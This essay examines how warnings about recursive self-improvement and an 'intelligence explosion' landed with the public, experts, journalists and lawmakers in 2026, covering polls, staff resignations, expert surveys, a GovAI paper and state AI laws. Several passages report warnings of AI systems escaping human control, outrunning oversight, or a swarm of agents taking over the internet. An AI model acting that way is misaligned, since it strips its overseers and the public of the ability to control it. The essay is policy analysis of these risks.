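If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they are working badly. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four Americans said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, and more than half said slowing AI development would be good. Gardels's *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026) argues that admitting the danger makes people more anxious. The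 experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also count against the idea that talk of catastrophe makes the public forget present harms. But the audience that matters to the companies may be investors, and the warnings might well impress them.

Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute make a different accusation, that the danger is real and Anthropic is making it worse. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, says the company's executives "wear two faces", warning the public about extinction while telling prospective investors that self-improvement is a "competitive advantage". The institute points to a leaked 2023 investor presentation about an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", and to Anthropic's recent filing to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, the company's AI model Claude writes over 90%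 of its own code, and Anthropic may soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

The filing is weaker evidence of boasting than it looks. American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks, so Anthropic would probably have had to discuss self-improvement even if its executives had preferred not to. The facts in the filing are both a selling point and a danger, and readers can't tell from the wording alone which the executives had in mind.

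The companies and their staff say that competition prevents any one of them from stopping. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now.

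Somebody could sincerely believe that self-improving AI risks disaster and still work on it. Suppose the risk of disaster is zero if neither of two companies starts a self-improvement loop, 20% if one does and 22% if both do. A company that expects its rival to start anyway adds only two percentage points of risk by joining in, and it gets a share of the profits and some influence over the result. Both companies can reason this way and end up at 22%, even if both would have preferred that neither started. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses this kind of choice and argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about how self-improvement would turn out.

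A company that cared only about money could give the same explanation, so what companies give up is better evidence than what they say. According to Axios, OpenAI paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face incident, and presumably gave something up by doing so. Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing. By November the institute was accusing Anthropic of abandoning its own promises to pause unsafe development. Someone who suspects that the warnings are advertising has reason to give more weight to the allegedly abandoned promises than to the June appeal.

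Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up counts against the view that the whole industry is exaggerating self-improvement to impress investors. It also creates a problem for advocates, because people who hear that progress has doubled at one leading company and not sped up significantly at another may decide that somebody is exaggerating. METR's assessment of Anthropic is easier to defend than a company's own figures because outsiders made it, and the Future of Life Institute cites METR's estimate against Anthropic. But sceptics can point to Anthropic's redactions.

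### What happened when staff quit

People who have just left an AI company are harder to accuse of advertising for it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) says that Coxon had worked at both companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026) quotes his warning that "there is a strong chance we could all die in the immediate future". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed there, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

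The news led the *Wall Street Journal*'s homepage, and Thompson writes that dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules. Within days several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, and critics in China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

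Attention clearly jumped, but it is much less clear that opinion shifted. In October 2025, before any of this, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. These figures can't show that concern rose, because someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster might call the risk moderate but wouldn't call disaster likely.

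The Reuters/Ipsos polls are a better guide because they asked the same question in August and September. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose by three points. If the two samples were about the same size, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of seven. So the polls don't rule out a modest effect, but they make a very large one unlikely, at least on this question. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon, because the Hugging Face incident and the executives' calls for a slowdown were in the news around the same time.

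A single resignation is also weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of quitting with a dire warning in a given year even if nothing is wrong. Then there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will do so that year. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are harder to explain this way, although signing a statement is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job.

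Campaigners have also begun to recruit people with no connection to AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to cover rogue AI. Viewers may well trust someone they watch every week more than they trust a chief executive. But if they find out a campaign coached that person, they may dismiss the video as advertising too.

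### How far experts agree

Advocates often answer the charge that these warnings are advertising by saying that scientists with nothing to sell give the same warning. In principle this is a good answer. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious. An executive, who finds the warning useful either way, might give it 60% of the time when the danger is serious and 40% of the time when it isn't. Hearing it should then raise the listener's estimate only to 27%. If an independent scientist would give it 60% of the time when the danger is serious and 10% of the time when it isn't, the estimate should rise from 20% to 60%.

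*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano once worked at OpenAI, so sceptics may not accept him as an outsider. But he spent years arguing that AI progress would be fairly gradual, so critics can't say he has always predicted a sudden catastrophe. Among insiders, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

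Surveys matter because a few alarmed scientists could be unusual. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. University of Queensland (2026) describes a survey of 272 AI experts that its researchers ran with MIT FutureTech. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute supported, covers national security professionals.

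The largest of these surveys is older and less alarming. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers and says that a few powerful voices dominate public debate with extreme promises and threats. Tech Brew (2025) gives the main figures.

| Source | Who answered | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech Brew | 4,260 AI researchers, summer 2024 | 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% about equal, 9% more risks |
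| University of Queensland | 272 AI experts, published June 2026 | At least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years |
| Institute for Security and Technology | National security experts, published September 2026 | A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing AI leadership |
| Sandle | AI researchers, published November 2026 | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI |

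These results are compatible, since a researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm, give catastrophe a 10% chance and want companies to slow down over that risk. Opinion may have changed since the first survey, which took place before models that reason step by step became common. But the table can't show whether it has, because the surveys asked different people different questions.

The wording of the questions also affects how alarmed researchers seem. O'Donovan's team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents their answers as very different from the headlines about doom. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance might still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. The survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors* instead asked AI researchers to estimate the probability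 of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that framing.

The November figure is the most useful to advocates and the easiest to misuse. It combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, and people can hold either view because of concerns about jobs or military uses rather than because they expect AI to improve itself. Before quoting it as the view of "most AI researchers", an advocate should check how the survey chose its researchers and what other answers it offered them.

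The Future of Life Institute goes much further than any of these surveys, saying experts agree that the "breakneck pursuit" of self-improvement will rapidly create systems people cannot control. Yet most of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expressed some scepticism about explosive growth. An advocate can accurately say that many experts think the danger is serious enough to act on, but a journalist can disprove a claim that experts agree on what will happen by finding one well-qualified sceptic.

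## What lawmakers and journalists have done with the warning

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a paper that asked governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. By the next day, news sites in South Korea and Romania were using the term. Repeating it doesn't necessarily mean sharing the concern behind it, and even politicians' concern may not lead to laws. So far the term has spread widely and some people are concerned, but there is little sign of laws aimed at automated AI research.

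### A paper for heads of government

Alan Chan of GovAI wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 17 others. They want attention "at the highest levels of government leadership", so they put the equations in a supplement and use the main text to compare AI investment to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. They also suggest auditors who would work inside AI companies, much as US inspectors work inside nuclear plants.

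Chan and colleagues also chose risks that politicians have reason to care about. Besides loss of control, they warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or let one branch of government overpower the others. They mention extinction well into the paper, as the extreme end of a range of outcomes. In a web summary, GovAI names heads of government among the intended readers. It doesn't use the word "extinction" there, and says instead that AI systems might "act to marginalize humanity".

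The paper is fairly open about uncertainty. Its central number is the "returns to research effort", which compares the growth in AI's research ability with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates may be too high, because computing power was growing quickly over the same period and may explain some of the progress.

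The paper's most quotable claim comes from the same estimates, which on average imply that each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI has already taken over all of the research and that neither chips nor data hold it back. The result is also very sensitive to the returns. The calculation uses about 1.4, and with 1.1 the same equation gives about five years instead of 17 months.

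GovAI's summary left out some of this doubt before any journalist saw the paper. It says preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. It doesn't mention limits on computing power, where the paper calls the evidence mixed, or the lack of data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

The paper makes three main requests:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report figures such as the share of research that AI does, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.
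- **Develop ways to steer and slow it.** Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, prepare to pause particular research workloads, and build tools for checking that other countries keep to an agreement.
- **Prepare for the effects.** This includes emergency plans, defences against biological attacks, and safeguards on how governments themselves use AI.

Chan and colleagues present most of their detailed proposals as things that policymakers "should consider". They also acknowledge that their advice carries a danger, because a government could use a power to slow research against every company except its favourite. This caution makes the paper easier to endorse but its uptake harder to measure, since almost any bill on AI reporting could count as a partial success.

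### Which caveats reached readers

Olson (2026) covered the paper for Axios on the day it came out, in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The article begins cautiously, saying that automation "could rapidly speed up" AI progress, but a few lines later it says AI that automates its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. A paragraph headed "Reality check" then says the explosion is far from certain and lists obstacles such as computing limits and long training runs. The article is fair as a whole, but readers who stop halfway come away with a prediction the researchers didn't make. Olson doesn't mention extinction or the threat to checks on power.

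The technology site The Next Web stayed closer to the paper. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) kept the word "could", listed all three of the paper's main risks, and kept the word "tentative" for the forecast that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

A South Korean report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The age when AI develops AI"; Jeong, 2026), was starker. It mentioned extinction in the opening paragraph, dropped the word "tentative" and included none of the obstacles. But it reported the policy proposals well, including supervisors based inside companies.

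In China, the business site Wallstreetcn put the five-week figure in its headline. But the article, Dong's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* ("'AI godfather' Hinton's first RSI paper"), also explained that the figure assumes full automation and continuing high returns. Dong wrote that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers only if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Olson and Stan give the same estimate without that condition.

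| Account | What came first | How likely it made an explosion sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GovAI's summary | AI's major role in building AI | Preliminary evidence suggests it could happen |
| Olson | Faster AI progress | "Will" happen, then "far from certain" |
| Stan | Automated research setting off an explosion | It could happen |
| Jeong | Loss of control, then extinction | It would follow if current trends continue |
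| Dong | A year's progress in five weeks | It depends on full automation and high returns |

These articles are too few to show how the press in general covered the paper, but they suggest that an advocate should put the main condition in the same sentence as the striking number. "If AI takes over all AI research and nothing else slows it down, a year's progress could take five weeks" is clumsy, but a journalist who quotes it has to quote the condition too.

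Careful wording gives a warning only limited protection, because headlines can drop its qualifiers. Fortune (2026) called the *Pacing the Frontier* letter from AI company staff "notably careful and slightly vague". When dpa covered the letter in July, it reported in its first sentence that the staff wanted safeguards that would allow AI's advance to be slowed "if necessary", but the headline in The Star, *More than 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026), left out that condition.

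Some headlines also presented the subject as a contest. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo set the paper's warning of extinction against a denial by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI runs out of control (Kim, 2026, *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”*). A reader could easily conclude that the choice is between doom and no problem at all, but the paper's position is that the evidence is mixed and the stakes justify preparing.

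### How reporters explained the term

Nine days before the paper appeared, the Associated Press published *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), which noted that AI companies define the term differently. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others mean AI that improves models with full autonomy.

The definition of self-improving AI affects how alarming it sounds in the news. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people had for years been using AI models to help build the next ones. In this sense, self-improvement is already routine. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, was talking about the fully autonomous kind when he called it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Fortune used his phrase in its headline for the story. A reader could therefore see self-improvement described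 as both routine and a terrible idea without noticing that Thickstun and Aguirre meant different things.

Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, introduced self-improving AI to Axios readers as "AI learning to make itself unstoppable". Scribner then defined it as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance, and said that reaching this threshold isn't dangerous in itself. The definition is reasonable, but by opening with "unstoppable", Scribner had already assumed loss of control, which is a separate step in the argument.

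*When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that some observers see the start of a feedback loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see something more like the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. Spreadsheets made accountants faster but didn't make them obsolete within months. Advocates need to be ready to answer this comparison by showing that AI is taking over more of the research each year and that the gains feed into the next system.

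Other writers repeated the term to criticise it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) called the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom" in the week that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Counting how often the press uses the term would not distinguish articles that treat the explosion as a sales pitch from those that warn about it.

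Coverage didn't always lead with self-improvement, even when the people giving the warning emphasised it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios. A few days later, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) opened with AI escaping human control. Its next example came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The public may therefore remember the warning as being about hacking.

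### What officials know and want

Most of the evidence on officials as an audience is old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in spring 2023.

| Local officials who... | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| wanted government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
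| wanted this, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| wanted this, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The increases are much too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to say what caused them. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, and by spring 2023 warnings about extinction were also in the news. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences. The officials' most common worries were about more familiar problems, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation.

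More than half of the local officials surveyed (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. A warning that depends on growth rates and research bottlenecks is hard for people in that position to assess. They may find it easier to judge a request for companies to report certain figures, since they can ask for evidence about an intelligence explosion without first deciding whether one is likely. Local officials can't regulate Anthropic or OpenAI, but Hatz and colleagues point out that local decisions sometimes shape state law, as Seattle's AI guidelines did in Washington.

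More recently, the campaign group ControlAI briefed British lawmakers and published an account of it. Accounts like this can help other advocates learn which questions politicians ask, but they are weak evidence that a message works. Suppose a group writes to 600 lawmakers, 100 agree to meet and 30 then sign a statement. The group can truthfully say that 30% of the lawmakers it met signed, but that is only 5% of those it approached, and some of the 30 may have agreed with the statement before the meeting. Politicians are also usually polite to visitors, and signing a statement is much easier than promoting a bill.

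With little extra effort, advocates could properly test whether their briefings change what lawmakers say and do. They could brief a randomly chosen half of the lawmakers who agree to a meeting, then compare the two halves before briefing the rest.

Lawmakers in Washington became more interested in the warning between 2025 and 2026. In October 2025, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that AI "doomers" had "lost their foothold with U.S. policymakers". By mid-September 2026, members of both parties in Congress were promoting bills to limit AI's progress, according to Dong's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?", 2026). The Hugging Face hack, Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown all came before Dong's report, so the change can't be credited to the argument about self-improvement alone.

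Officials can also take fast progress seriously without committing to anything. In June 2026, Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* to help policymakers plan, and labelled it "not a statement of policy". The office had developed an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 but didn't publish it until April 2025, a small example of the slowness that advocates worry about.

Someone can also accept the concern but distrust the people raising it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it be used as a pretext for entrenching American AI companies or escalating rivalry with China.

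### Trump's change of tone

President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 moved from denying the risk to accepting part of it. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). On 4 October, he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

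In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that he told foreign leaders in a speech on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

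Trump's tone changed much more than his policy did. He still opposed regulation in November, as he had in September. It is also unclear which concern he had adopted, since "bad elements" could equally mean criminals using AI or AI escaping control. A task force with "super intelligence" in its name might work on staying ahead of China and do nothing to slow automated research.

The announcement came six days after the paper by Chan and colleagues, but nothing in the reports connects the two. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models, and the White House had been under pressure over AI for weeks.

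### Laws that don't measure automated research

Several governments have adopted rules for the most advanced AI. Most deal with catastrophic risks in general and would apply whether or not AI improves itself.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, November 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

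Chan and colleagues looked at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They concluded that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report. So even a rule that covers internal systems may not reveal that progress is speeding up. CSET also found that early transparency laws don't focus on signs of automated AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

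Illinois's audits could fill part of this gap if auditors ask how much research AI is doing. But the audits don't start until 2028, and Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by then AI will be completing research projects that would take people months.

The deadlines in these laws are also based on something like today's pace of progress. If progress were ten times faster, as in the paper's five-week calculation, a company could make five months' worth of progress at today's pace in the 15 days California gives it to report an incident. It could make a decade's worth in the year between audits. An advocate could use this comparison to show a legislator why speed matters, without claiming that an explosion is certain.

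All of these measures came before the September paper, so they are not evidence that it worked. The EU published its code in July 2025, California and New York adopted their laws later that year, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Older versions of the warning may have influenced some of the measures' drafters, but most voters already wanted more regulation, and lawmakers had many other reasons to act, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

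A sponsor's statement or a drafting record that cited self-improvement would be better evidence of influence. A law that required companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how fast their systems are improving, would be better still. Legislators would have little reason to ask for those numbers unless they were worried about automated AI research.
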